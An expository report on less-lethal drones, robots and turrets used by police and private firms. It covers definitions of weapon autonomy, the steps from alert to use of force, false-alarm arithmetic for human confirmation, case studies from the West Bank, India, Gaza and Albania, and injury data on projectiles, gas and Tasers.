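# Less-lethal autonomous weapons: the policy debate over their use by police and private firms

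## What less-lethal autonomous weapons are

A less-lethal autonomous weapon is a machine that, once someone switches it on, selects a person and applies force to them without a further human decision. It uses something less deadly than a bullet, such as an electric shock, pepper spray or a rubber round. The machine may be a drone, a robot on wheels or legs, or a turret fixed to a wall. Most of the armed drones and robots that companies now sell to police and private buyers are not autonomous in this sense, because a person still steers and fires them remotely. The policy debate covers both kinds. Some critics object to any armed police robot, whether a person or software fires it, while others worry mainly about how much software will take over from the operator.

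*United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) defines less-lethal weapons as those with a lower risk of death or serious injury than firearms "in the course of expected or reasonably foreseen use". UN Human Rights avoids the term "non-lethal", reasoning that any weapon can kill, but companies and some official documents still use it.

### Four families of weapon

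The part of the machine that applies force is its payload. On many robots a payload is an accessory, like a camera or a gripping arm, so the owner can arm or disarm the same robot by changing what is attached. The payloads relevant to this report fall into four types.

Electric weapons, also called conducted energy weapons, typically fire two darts on thin wires and send pulses of current through the body. The current makes the muscles contract involuntarily, which stops purposeful movement. The best-known brand is the Taser. Police chemical weapons, known as riot control agents, include pepper spray and tear gas. They irritate the eyes, airways and skin, usually for up to about three hours. Impact weapons fire kinetic impact projectiles (rubber or plastic bullets, sponge rounds, beanbags), which hurt by blunt force and should not penetrate the body. Light and sound weapons overload the senses.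 Lasers or bright LEDs dazzle the eyes, and acoustic devices emit noise loud enough to cause pain or loss of balance.

All of these can do serious harm, though under different conditions. A Taser is especially dangerous to someone standing on a roof, who cannot break the fall, and pepper spray to someone in an unventilated room. Police also carry batons and, in some countries, use water cannon, but neither comes up much in the debate over drones and robots.

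### Three degrees of machine control

Lawyers, soldiers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about what makes a weapon autonomous. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) find no broadly agreed definition, but identify a "standard view", shared by the US military, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, that an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without human input at the time. This view applies however deadly the weapon is. The usual wording comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that expressly covers both lethal and non-lethal force. The directive binds the American armed forces and not the police, but its terms are clear enough to use here.

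Imagine a drone with a canister of pepper spray that patrols a warehouse yard at night.

The simplest version is a remotely operated weapon. A guard in a control room watches the video, flies the drone to an intruder, points the nozzle and presses the button. The drone may hold its own height and avoid walls, as many ordinary drones do, but the guard alone decides who gets sprayed.

In a semi-autonomous version, the guard sees three people on the screen and taps one of them. Software then follows that person, keeps the nozzle aimed and may even choose when to spray. The Department of Defense still classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if software controls the timing of fire, as long as an operator chooses the target.

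With an autonomous weapon, the guard switches the drone on at dusk and makes no further choice. Software detects someone in the yard, classes that person as an intruder and releases the spray. The drone is still autonomous if the guard watches with a stop button, because it will spray unless the guard intervenes. The Department of Defense treats this arrangement as a kind of autonomous weapon, which it calls "operator-supervised".

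The most important distinction is therefore who chooses the target, and it can be blurry in practice. Suppose the guard instructs the drone to spray "anyone inside the fence after midnight". Under the military definition, an operator can select a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but naming a general class of targets does not count as selection. The guard has therefore not selected the targets, which would make the drone autonomous. If the guard instead specified "those three men by the gate", that would count as human selection.

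A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to qualify as autonomous. Lundgren and Wood point out that the standard view covers purely mechanical devices, including landmines. A tear gas canister wired to a motion sensor would fit the definition, as would a drone with face recognition, though the canister would be far less able to tell a burglar from a cleaner. Some governments have preferred narrower definitions. The British defence ministry's 2017 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any machine then in existence could have met that test, and a policing law that copied such a definition would regulate almost nothing.

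A weapon's degree of autonomy can also change while its hardware stays the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written in 2026 as the Pentagon began a review of its directive, gives the example of the Altius, a military drone made by Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission alone, but according to the company's chief executive, an operator must still approve each attack, so its users run it as a semi-autonomous weapon. If a police drone's software can already find and follow people, making the drone autonomous may take only a new setting, a software update or a revised line in the department's manual, and an inspector who looked only at the hardware would miss the change.

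### Users, sellers and what is on sale

Police, prisons, border forces and, more recently, schools use less-lethal weapons. UN Human Rights guidance on these weapons counts immigration and border agencies as law enforcement. It also addresses private security companies, whose guards may protect anything from a shopping centre to a mine. Property owners, from a farmer to a warehouse company, could use a fixed turret or a patrol drone against trespassers without involving the police.

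The sellers are also a mix of weapons makers, drone and robot makers, and firms that combine the two. The Intercept's *Specter of Drones Firing Tear Gas on Crowds Worries Human Rights Group* (2015) described research by Michael Crowley, who had already found companies around the world promoting ways to release tear gas by remote control, including fixed systems that could flood a prison and drones that could drop pepper spray. DroneLife (2016) reported that Vanguard Defense Industries offered police a drone, the ShadowHawk, with the option of a grenade launcher, a Taser projectile or a 12-gauge shotgun.

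Marketing far outpaced use, at least in the United States. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) calls the arming of police robots rare but not unprecedented, and notes that police abroad have used robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. In the best-known American case, in 2016, Dallas police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman who had shot dead five officers. A person controlled that robot throughout. Paul Scharre, who helped write the US policy on autonomous weapons, said in CNAS's *San Francisco Considers Allowing Law Enforcement Robots to Use Lethal Force* (2022) that the robots police use are not autonomous, because a human still controls them.

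Newer products follow the same pattern. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reports that pilots at Mithril Defense's Texas headquarters control the pepper-spray drones the company is supplying to schools in three American states. But there are signs of a move towards more automation. When Axon, the Taser's maker, announced a drone version of the weapon in 2022, it called the product remotely operated, yet Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022) reported that the company was also developing targeting algorithms. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) expects police robots to become gradually more autonomous, until they can aim weapons without fine human control. Robots that only aimed would be semi-autonomous, because a person would still choose the target. It is hard to tell from present products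 how soon robots might choose targets too.

### How the dispute differs from the one over battlefield weapons

The phrase "killer robots" usually refers to weapons of war, which states have discussed for years in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) extends the worry about weak rules in war to the United States, where lawmakers and residents are discovering how little restrains armed police machines. The parallel is useful but limited, because the CCW talks concern *lethal* autonomous weapons and two features of the domestic debate have no good counterpart in them.

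One difference is the legal position of the person targeted. In war, a soldier may generally attack an enemy fighter because of who that fighter is, but police may not use force against a suspect on that basis. UN Human Rights says law enforcement officers may use force only when strictly necessary, only as much as the situation requires, and never as punishment. It would allow pepper spray only where an officer has reason to believe that someone faces an imminent threat of injury, and it defines "imminent" as a matter of seconds. This test is much harder to automate than recognising a tank. A camera can establish that a man is inside a fence, but judging whether he is about to hurt somebody, or is lost, drunk or cannot hear the warning, requires interpreting conduct and context that trained officers also misjudge.

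As The Intercept explained, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the use of riot control agents in warfare but lets police use them, subject to vague limits on types and quantities. A police force that sprayed rioters from a drone might therefore comply with the treaty, even though an army would break it by doing the same to enemy troops.

The other difference is that there is a serious case that these weapons save lives. UN Human Rights says that officers who carry only a baton and a gun may put themselves and the public at greater risk, and UN principles from 1990 urged states to develop weapons that incapacitate without killing. Using a robot strengthens the case in some situations, since nobody has to walk into a room with an armed man. California Governor Gavin Newsom relied on this reasoning when he vetoed a drone bill that had no exception for police. In a statement quoted by Police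 Magazine, he wrote that agencies sometimes use remotely operated robots to deliver less-lethal force, either to drive armed and barricaded suspects into the open or to protect officers.

Critics answer that the comparison with a gun holds only where an officer would otherwise have fired one. Where officers would otherwise have talked, waited or used their hands, the robot adds force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in 2021 for a complete ban on arming police robots and drones, even with less-lethal weapons, because it expects police to start using equipment bought for emergencies in ordinary policing. It gave the example of the cell-site simulator, a phone-tracking device first used on foreign battlefields, which later helped police catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. The example shows that such drift happens, but not how often a Taser drone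 would replace a pistol rather than talking or waiting.

EFF's other arguments depend on the degree of machine control, which is one reason to distinguish the three degrees. Against remotely operated weapons, it argues that an officer watching a screen knows less about what is happening than one on the scene, sees fewer chances to de-escalate and may feel less empathy for the person targeted. Against autonomous weapons, it points to the errors of face recognition and gunshot detectors, and asks who would be held responsible for a wrongful injury when the police could blame the manufacturer and the manufacturer could invoke trade secrets. Evidence that remote operators are careful and well informed would answer the objection to remote operation but would not address the errors of autonomous weapons.

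Distance can also be a reason for restraint. Governing, a magazine on state and local government, notes that officers may use force to protect their own safety, whereas a robot has no life to protect. An operator two streets away can wait. On that view, the robot removes one of the most common justifications for force but also makes force easier to apply, so much depends on the rules the operator works under. The Policing Project's *Police Robots* takes a position between those of EFF and the police agencies. It argues that robots and drones can improve safety but can also threaten civil rights, so legislators should regulate them rather than ban them or leave their use unrestricted.

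### The questions to settle

In 2022, San Francisco relied on the distinction between lethal and less-lethal weapons when it barred its police from using robots for deadly force, after first moving to allow it. Scharre accepted a similar distinction. The Week's *The rise and regulation of killer police robots* recounts that he opposed lethal police robots but told The New York Times that police could use robots to deliver tear gas or flash-bang grenades. EFF thinks a ban on deadly force alone leaves out much of the danger. Whether the distinction is sound enough to base a law on depends on medical evidence about the weapons, what changes when a machine delivers them, and how much they replace deadlier force rather than add to the force used.

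The legal limits on these systems depend on who uses them. The US Constitution limits the force police may use, with or without a robot, as the ACLU has pointed out, but it generally does not bind private guards or homeowners. State legislators disagree about whom to restrict. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York proposal to restrict civilians and a Montana proposal that would bar everyone, including local police.

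The remaining option is to control sales. In June 2026 EFF argued that whether American police arm their drones depended more on companies' ethical commitments than on any law. A company can abandon such a commitment when its management or market changes. Even if a company keeps its commitment, a buyer may later attach a weapon to an unarmed drone. The ShadowHawk's listed options include both a Taser projectile and a shotgun, which suggests that there may be little difference between a less-lethal sale and a lethal one.

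## How an armed drone or robot finds a person and applies force

An armed drone or robot finds a person and applies force in eight steps, and software can handle some of them while a person does the rest. A drone that flies itself across a city is still a remotely operated weapon if a pilot chooses the target and presses the trigger on arrival. When police and drone makers call a drone "autonomous", they usually mean that it flies itself.

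| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | An emergency call, a gunshot sensor, a plate reader or an officer's request for backup | A place to go and a reason to go there |
| Travel | The location, a map, the weather | A machine on the scene with a working video link |
| Detection | Ordinary or thermal video | A mark on the screen for each person in view |
| Identification | The marked people, plus a description, a watch list or a rule | One person (or group) treated as the suspect |
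| Decision | What the suspect is doing, and the rules on force | An order to fire, wait or leave |
| Aiming | The suspect's position and movement | A payload pointed at a body or a patch of ground |
| Delivery | The order to fire | A shock, gas or a projectile, on the suspect or on someone else |
| Aftermath | A person who is hurt, caught or running | First aid, an arrest, a record |

### Alert and travel

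The early steps of the process are the most automated, mainly on drones that carry only cameras. In a drone-as-first-responder programme, police keep drones on rooftops or in docks around a city and send them to emergency calls, often ahead of any officer. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from a testing centre linked to the US Justice Department, describes three ways of launching one. A pilot can stand beside it on the roof or fly it from a desk elsewhere, or a sensor such as a gunshot detector can trigger the launch with very little human involvement.

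In Brookhaven, Georgia, people decide whether to launch a drone. An operator listens to emergency calls live, runs through a mental checklist and asks a rooftop pilot to send one. The programme handled more than 1,700 calls in 2024. Its drones arrived in 70 seconds on average and were first on the scene at 72% of the calls. Miami Beach also flies most missions by hand, but CJTTEC found it testing a feature that lets an officer who wants backup at a traffic stop broadcast a location from a body camera, which a drone then flies to without a pilot steering. Aerodome, a commercial product, automates more of the process. Its software can determine whether an emergency call merits a drone and then launch the nearest one. Calgary Police Service in Canada is taking a more cautious approach in its trial, in which a sworn officer trained as a pilot deploys the drone remotely.

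These programmes are spreading quickly in the United States. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire departments, held the federal waivers they need to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, according to records that EFF reported on. The Federal Aviation Administration simplified the waiver process in April 2025 and issued more waivers in the next ten months than in the previous seven years. A waiver only permits an agency to fly this way, and CJTTEC, writing after the change, thought several dozen agencies had a programme running but said nobody knew the exact number.

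Neither figure counts armed drones. CJTTEC compared the published policies of three departments (Brookhaven, Chula Vista in California and Montgomery County in Maryland), and all three rule out weapons. The programmes matter to this debate because a department that already has the docks, dispatch software, video link and trained pilots could arm its drones by adding a payload and changing its policy. EFF (2025), in a review of the year, listed tear gas among the things that could be added to such drones. The drones also spend much of their time on minor matters. EFF cites an analysis of Chula Vista's flights which found that many responded to calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music.

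Automated flight also lets one operator run several drones at once. An operator with divided attention may miss some footage from a camera drone, but with an armed drone they may miss a minute of shouting or surrender just before the software prompts them for a decision. Miami Beach has at least two people on duty for its drone programme during the week and on event weekends. One flies and studies the scene while the other handles the radio. A police force could not staff armed drones this way and also save on staff by having one operator run several.

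Wind, rain and cold shorten or prevent drone flights, and in dense cities other wireless networks can interfere with the link between drone and controller. A closed door or a staircase can block a ground robot. Designers must decide in advance what an armed machine does when the link drops. For a remotely operated weapon, the safe response is to lock the payload and land or return to base. An autonomous weapon could continue without the link, which is part of its appeal to armies, but nobody could then stop it.

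People on the ground can also interfere with drones. In February 2024, protesting farmers in India flew kites near drones that were dropping tear gas, aiming to tangle them in the strings and bring them down, according to The News Minute's *Watch protesting farmers fly kites to counter drones dropping tear gas shells*. However, a drone loaded with gas canisters could injure people if it fell into a crowd.

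An error in the alert may do more damage than any of these, because it carries through to every later step. Police1, a news site for American police, describes a case in Palm Springs, California, where a plate reader flagged a stolen car, officers on the ground located it, and a drone moved overhead while they detained the driver without incident. The drone used no force. If the plate reader had mistaken another car's plate for the stolen one, the pilot and the officers would all have believed they were looking at a thief. If the drone had also been armed, someone would have decided whether to fire while holding that belief.

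### Detection and identification

Detection means finding people in the camera image. Software does this well in good light and on open ground, but less well when people overlap, stand behind something or are hidden by smoke. Gas from the first tear gas canister can also block the view of the camera used to aim the second.

Identification is harder. The system or its operator has to decide which person in view is the suspect, based on who they are, where they are or how they behave.

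Claims about a Chinese police robot's ability to identify people go beyond what is known about its use. Global Times' *Chinese researchers develop amphibious spherical robot assisting in police patrol* (2024) describes a 125-kilogram sphere that patrolled a shopping area in Wenzhou alongside officers. It can reach 35 kilometres an hour, and its designers at Zhejiang University have fitted it with net guns, tear spray, smoke bombs and acoustic devices. The German technology outlet heise reports in *Fighting crime* that the robot can recognise wanted people by their faces and then either inform officers or incapacitate the suspect with its own weapons. The robot would be an autonomous weapon if software controlled the decision to incapacitate someone.

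China's amphibious spherical robot is probably not an autonomous weapon yet. Robohorizon's *China Deploys Amphibious Robocop Sphere* (2025) says the robot is remote-controlled for now, though its developers aim for full autonomy. Global Times says that a video shows it moving without human control, but does not say who would fire the net or the spray. Both accounts could be true if the sphere can steer itself along a street while a person controls the weapons, which would make it a remotely operated weapon on a partly self-driving body. This classification is provisional because the evidence is weak. Robohorizon is a small robotics site, and Global Times is Chinese state media.

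Other developers want to select people by their behaviour. In 2018 researchers showed an experimental drone system trained to spot punching, kicking, stabbing and shooting in a crowd. Chad Morris, an American police lieutenant, cites it in his Police1 essay *Can new technology mitigate the largest threat to police legitimacy?* He imagines a weapon that would use body movements and biometric signs to predict a fight and set its own level of force to match. He concedes that it might mistake a harmless gesture for a threat. That is a greater worry for his weapon than for the 2018 drone, because a punch is a visible act, while the signs that someone might throw one are also signs of being frightened, ill or angry at the police.

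Tracking software can also switch to the wrong person a few seconds after a correct identification. It follows a person from one video frame to the next by position and appearance, so when two people in dark jackets cross paths, the label can move from the one the operator selected to the other.

### The decision to use force

A person or a machine must now judge whether the suspect's conduct justifies force. Morris would like machines to do more of this judging. He argues that officers decide in fear and then face lawsuits and public anger, so a system that took "the guesswork" out of when and how much force to use would protect them and could save lives. In his essay, written for a California police leadership course, he imagines possible futures and does not describe a working product.

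Morris quotes the best-known objection, from the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns. Heyns argues that whoever programs an autonomous weapon decides about force in advance, based on hypothetical cases rather than a real emergency. An officer may be allowed drastic measures in an emergency, but Heyns does not think a programmer may therefore authorise them in the abstract. Better sensors would not remove this objection, because it concerns when the decision is made and what the person making it knows at the time.

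The usual compromise is human confirmation, in which the software finds and flags a suspect and a person approves or refuses the use of force. This makes the weapon semi-autonomous, and vendors and police can truthfully say that a human decides. The protection that confirmation gives depends heavily on how rare real attackers are.

### Why a good detector still produces mostly false alarms

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no actual product. Suppose that software watches schools, stations and shops for people about to commit an attack. Count one person in view for one day as a person-day, and assume one real attacker in every 10 million person-days. Assume that the detector never misses the attacker and that it wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless people, which means it is right about 999 in every 1,000. Then, for each real attacker:

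10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 false alarms

Now add a reviewer who rejects 99% of the false alarms and always approves the real one:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 harmless people approved as targets

So 100 of the 101 approvals are mistakes, even though the machine and the person would each score at least 99% on a test of harmless cases.

At a single site with 1,000 people a day, this means one false alarm a day, one wrongful approval about every 100 days and one real attacker about every 27 years. A control room covering 500 such sites would receive 500 alarms a day, roughly one a minute over an eight-hour shift. Its staff would approve force against five harmless people a day and see a real attacker every 20 days. With the same reviewer, the detector would have to flag only one harmless person in 100,000, instead of one in 1,000, to reduce wrongful approvals to one per attacker.

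Defenders of these systems can reasonably reply that nobody needs to run the detector on everyone all day. The drone could stay in its box until a teacher, a guard or a gunshot sensor raises the alarm. Suppose that one alert in ten is genuine and that each scene has 1,000 people. Ten alerts then expose 10,000 people to the detector. At the same error rate, it flags about ten harmless people for each real attacker, compared with 10,000 under constant scanning. The reviewer would wrongly approve one harmless person as a target for every ten attackers. An independent alert therefore improves safety far more than any plausible improvement in the camera software, so a buyer should first ask what triggers the system.

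The reply depends on two assumptions that are likely to fail in an emergency. The first is that the 0.1% figure, which came from an ordinary day, also holds during an attack, when harmless people run, crouch, hide and pick up objects to defend themselves. The second, which underlies the 99% figure, is that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. But a man holding an umbrella like a rifle is likely to fool both, and a reviewer who has just heard of a gunman will be more inclined to see one.

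### The person who confirms

Speed makes the reviewer's job harder. Companies sell armed drones partly on their speed, and the school systems that CBS News covered aim to find and deter a shooter within seconds. In three seconds, a reviewer can check whether the marked person is holding something long and dark, but would need more time or a phone call to find out whether it is a rifle or a tripod, or whether the person is an off-duty officer.

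Experiments on automated aids suggest that people under such conditions rely on the machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, and gave some of them a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the computer missed events it failed to announce, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it. Volunteers without it monitored the instruments better. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and because of it a reviewer who rejects 99% of false alarms in a calm test could easily reject far fewer in real use.

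Long runs of false alarms can have the opposite effect. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people who search images for something that seldom appears often miss it when it does. A reviewer who has dismissed thousands of false alarms caused by umbrellas may also dismiss a real rifle. Both experiments used laboratory tasks rather than armed drones, so the size of either effect on a police operator is a guess. Still, they give reason to doubt that having a human confirm every shot provides a fixed level of safety, because the same person could approve too readily in the first minutes after a reported shooting and reject too readily after months of quiet.

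Whether a human reviewer catches the software's mistakes depends partly on the system's design. If the screen shows only the two-second clip that set off the alarm, with a red box and the words "armed intruder", the reviewer has only the information the software selected. A wider view, the original emergency call and a line to someone on the scene would give the reviewer grounds to disagree. Supervisors can insert staged false alarms to learn how often reviewers catch them, and can set the system to hold fire if nobody responds in time. Allowing more time for the decision may be the simplest safeguard, but a drone sold on reaching an attacker within seconds gives up much of a robot's ability to wait.

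### Aiming and delivery

The clearest documented case of automated aiming is in the occupied West Bank, where the Israeli army installed twin turrets above the Al Arub refugee camp and another system in the city of Hebron in 2022. They fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) describes soldiers in a guard tower who choose a target on a screen and press a button to fire. The chief executive of Smart Shooter, the manufacturer, said that soldiers can follow particular people in a crowd and lock the turret onto a particular part of the body, and that the system fires only after algorithms have accounted for wind, distance and velocity. Because soldiers still choose the target, the turrets are semi-autonomous weapons. An army spokesman, quoted in Vice's *Israel Deploys AI Powered Turret in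 the West Bank*, said that the trial did not include remote control of live gunfire.

The army and the company argue that better aim reduces injuries because soldiers can avoid bystanders and target "less sensitive" areas of the body. Scharre acknowledged that machines with better aim and no emotions could reduce violence, though he worried about the lack of international rules. But residents of Al Arub said the turrets fire without warning, faster than soldiers do, and have repeatedly covered the camp in gas. One shopkeeper said people had learned to keep doors and windows shut.

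Both accounts could be true, because precise aim reduces the harm from sponge rounds much more than the harm from gas. A sponge round does less damage if it hits a thigh rather than an eye, but gas from a canister that lands exactly where the soldier intended still spreads into the houses around it. Supporting the army's claim would require injury counts from before and after the turrets arrived, which neither side gave the Los Angeles Times.

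Tear gas dropped from drones is aimed even less precisely. In February 2024 the authorities in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop it on farmers who were trying to march to Delhi. Deccan Herald's *What are Drone Tear Smoke Launchers used by Haryana* traces the device to the Border Security Force, a paramilitary body whose tear-smoke unit introduced it in 2022. It can drop several shells and has a maximum range of 400 to 500 metres. The published accounts mention no software that picks targets, so the drone is best classed as a remotely operated weapon. The operator targets a stretch of road rather than a person, and the gas affects everyone there. The drone's reach also caused legal confusion. Rediff's *Farmers' stir* (2024) reports that an official in neighbouring Punjab objected that the drone had dropped shells on farmers on Punjab's side of the border, and asked his counterpart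 in Haryana to keep it out.

Israel used drones to drop gas in Gaza from 2018, and its police adopted them inside Israel in 2022. *The Gaza Strip and Israel*, a case study by the civil liberties network INCLO and the medical charity Physicians for Human Rights, describes a drone that carries a camera and several capsules, which it can release one at a time or all together. A UN commission of inquiry found that a drone had dropped gas on a field hospital in Gaza that was clearly marked with medical signs, even though a camera should let the operator see who is below. The operator either misread the picture or saw the signs and released the gas anyway. Automated aiming would not have helped in either case, because the failure was in the choice of target.

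The two organisations consider the weapon inherently inaccurate and warn that capsules can fall on people's heads or into their eyes. They add that gas from above may cause panic rather than an orderly retreat. A crowd can run away from a line of police with gas launchers, but may have no obvious direction in which to escape a drone overhead. Photographs from 2022 show worshippers at Jerusalem's al-Aqsa mosque fleeing falling capsules in all directions.

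In the most recent case, on 28 November 2026, police in Tirana, Albania, used drones to drop tear gas on demonstrators during a large anti-government protest. This was a first for the country, according to Sula's *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (2026). Oslobođenje's *Sukobi u Tirani na Dan nezavisnosti* (2026) relayed social media claims that the canisters fell from directly above the crowd, where they could hit people. One drone came down, and a photograph of its electronics in Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* shows the name Specrys. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights identify an Israeli company of that name as the maker of the release system used in Gaza, but the label does not show who sold the device or when. Gazeta Shqip also reported that police gave no warning before using the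 drones. There is no sign that software chose where the gas fell, so the Tirana drones too look like remotely operated weapons.

A rubber round that misses the suspect can hit someone else, and the operator's camera, zoomed in on the suspect, may not show who is standing behind. EFF warns that a gunman may shoot at a drone sent to stop him, a small moving target, and hit people running away behind it. EFF also says it is unclear whether these drones can see what is behind them, and that the public demonstrations it has watched involve drones crashing into stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. Such demonstrations test aiming and delivery, which are the easier steps, but not identification or the decision to use force.

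### What happens afterwards

A drone can knock someone down or temporarily blind them, but it cannot handcuff them or rinse their eyes. Some first-responder drones can drop a defibrillator or an overdose treatment, but someone still has to be there to use it. An officer who fires a Taser is usually a few steps away and can see whether the person is breathing. When an armed drone arrives 70 seconds after the call, help may be minutes behind, and an operator who has switched to another drone's screen may not notice that the person needs it. Any plan for armed drones therefore has to get people to the scene at about the same time, which reduces the savings that make drones attractive.

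Gas can also cause an arrest to fail, because it scatters the person police want along with the rest of the crowd. That person is then hard to pick out, since others nearby also have red eyes and are running from the gas.

After force is used, the only clear advantage machines have is in keeping records. First-responder drones already store video, flight paths and times, which are much better evidence than an officer's memory of a struggle. Brookhaven publishes a map of its drone flights with a summary of each incident. To investigate a wrongful use of force, an investigator would also need to know what the software flagged and why, what the operator could see, how many seconds passed before approval, and how many earlier alarms the same operator had approved or refused. Those counts are needed to tell whether the operator reviews alarms carefully or approves them all.

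A record is also useful only if outsiders can obtain it. After the protest in Tirana, Gazeta Shqip asked when and under what contract the police had acquired the drones, and which protocol authorises dropping gas on a crowd that includes journalists and passers-by.

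## What makes a weapon less-lethal

Armed forces mostly judge whether a weapon is less-lethal by what its designer intended it to do, while UN Human Rights judges by how likely the weapon is to kill or seriously injure someone in the ways people can be expected to use it.

The US Department of Defense, which still uses the term "non-lethal", defines these weapons in *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013) as those "explicitly designed and primarily employed" to incapacitate people or equipment immediately while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. Their effects should be reversible, meaning that the target can later function as before. NATO adopted a similar definition in 1999, covering weapons designed to incapacitate or repel people with a low probability of death or permanent injury.

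Neither definition rules out deaths. The Department of Defense says these weapons do not eliminate the risk of death and are not meant to. The directive also requires developers to study a weapon's effects on the human body before troops use it, so a commander should have test results as well as a label. The directive binds only the military, so a police force that buys a weapon with the same label may not get such a study.

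The UN definition compares a weapon's risk with a firearm's. It covers weapons either designed or intended for use on people, so the user's purpose counts as well as the designer's.

The two tests give different results for improvised weapons. Suppose a police pilot flies an ordinary camera drone into the back of a fleeing man. The American and NATO policies exclude equipment that wasn't designed to incapacitate, even if it does so without killing. The drone is therefore not a non-lethal weapon under those policies, and nobody has a duty to test its effects on the body. Under the UN definition, it becomes a less-lethal weapon once police intend to use it this way, provided the risk is lower than a gun's, and someone has to assess that risk.

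The design test and the UN test can also classify a purpose-built weapon differently. A rubber-coated metal bullet passes the design test however soldiers fire it, because its maker meant it to hurt without killing. Under the UN test, its classification depends on how a particular force uses it. If the force's members regularly fire from too close, or at faces, the risk of serious injury may approach that of a firearm.

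The UN test suits police regulation better than a test based on the designer's intent, because it considers the harm a weapon does. But it compares weapons with guns, which are so dangerous that a weapon could pass easily and still blind people. The test also requires injury rates, which nobody has for most of these weapons.

### Injuries from projectiles and gas

Most of the numbers in this debate come from two 2017 systematic reviews by Haar, Iacopino and colleagues. *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* screened 3,228 publications on rubber bullets, beanbags and similar rounds and found 26 with usable injury data. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* applied a similar method to tear gas and pepper spray.

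| | Impact projectiles | Chemical irritants |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 26 | 31 |
| People injured | 1,984 | 5,131 |
| Deaths | 53 | 2 |
| People permanently disabled | 300 | 58 |
| Share of injuries rated severe | 71% (survivors only) | 8.7% |

In both reviews a severe injury is one that needs professional medical care. The gas review, however, also counts watering eyes and sore throats as minor injuries, which pulls its severe share down. (One passage in it gives 67 people disabled instead of 58.)

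The severity of projectile injuries depended heavily on the part of the body hit. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 ended in permanent blindness, while seven of 738 injuries to arms and legs caused permanent disability. Head and neck injuries accounted for about half the deaths. Penetrating wounds, which these rounds are not supposed to cause, accounted for 56% of deaths.

Because of how the studies chose their patients, 53 deaths among 1,984 people can't be read as a death rate of about 3%. One of the 26 studies was an Israeli forensic series that included only people who had died, and it supplied 17 of the 53 deaths. Another covered 154 people with eye injuries from the Palestinian uprising. All of them were permanently disabled, and they make up more than half of the 300 people with permanent disabilities.

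These figures are also hard to apply to police drones because they cover a mix of ammunition. Haar and colleagues report that rounds containing metal caused 237 of the 300 disabilities, although that category includes beanbag rounds, which hold lead pellets. Studies from Israel and the Palestinian territories recorded 42 of the deaths. The three American studies covered rubber, plastic and beanbag rounds and recorded four deaths among 242 injured people. The rounds American police use can therefore kill, but the rate can't be estimated from these studies.

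The studies don't show how many uses injured nobody, because they start with people who reached a doctor or a mortuary. Police in most countries have no legal duty to collect injury data, and manufacturers need not keep injury records either. If the 26 studies had included everyone hit by a projectile, the death rate would be about one in 37. If projectiles hit ten people for each one in the studies, and the studies missed no deaths, the rate would be about one in 370. The studies surely missed some deaths, which would raise that rate by an unknown amount.

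Haar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate an injury rate, but they still conclude that impact projectiles are not appropriate for crowd control. I think that conclusion holds without one, because it is based on how inaccurate the rounds are and how badly they injure the head.

 It applies to crowds, though, and not to a lone armed suspect, where the alternative may be a bullet.

The gas review has its own distortions. About seven in ten of the injured people it counted came from one American study of calls to a poison control system about pepper spray. That study recorded no deaths or lasting disabilities. The review's table lists two deaths, but the count leaves out stampedes. Haar and colleagues list four panics linked to chemical irritants, in Egypt, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Zimbabwe and South Africa, which killed at least 89 people.

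One of those two was a man in Bahrain who stopped breathing after someone fired tear gas inside his home. The other died of a brain injury that the blow from a gas projectile helped cause. Such blows also caused 18 of the 58 disabilities, including blindness and lost limbs. Most of the blows came from canisters that people fired. A canister dropped from a drone hits with less speed, but dropping one over a crowd still adds a risk of head injury to the risk from the gas.

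Later research has mostly reported more cases. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* describes patients at one hospital after the George Floyd protests of 2020, among them a 24-year-old man with bleeding in and around the brain. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a 2024 review of eye injuries from Swiss police weapons, raises the possibility that under-reporting keeps such weapons in use longer and leads police to use them more freely.

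### Deaths after Taser use

There are large counts of deaths after Taser use and, unusually, a study that counted the uses. *Shock Tactics* (Reuters, 2017) documented 1,005 deaths in the United States after police used Tasers. Reuters obtained autopsy findings for 712 of them, and in 153 the coroner or medical examiner named the Taser as a cause or contributing factor. *Lethal Restraint* (Associated Press and partners, 2024) covered a wider range of force. It counted 1,036 deaths between 2012 and 2021 after police used methods not meant to kill, including shocks, blows and holding people face down. Medical officials held the police at least partly responsible in about half.

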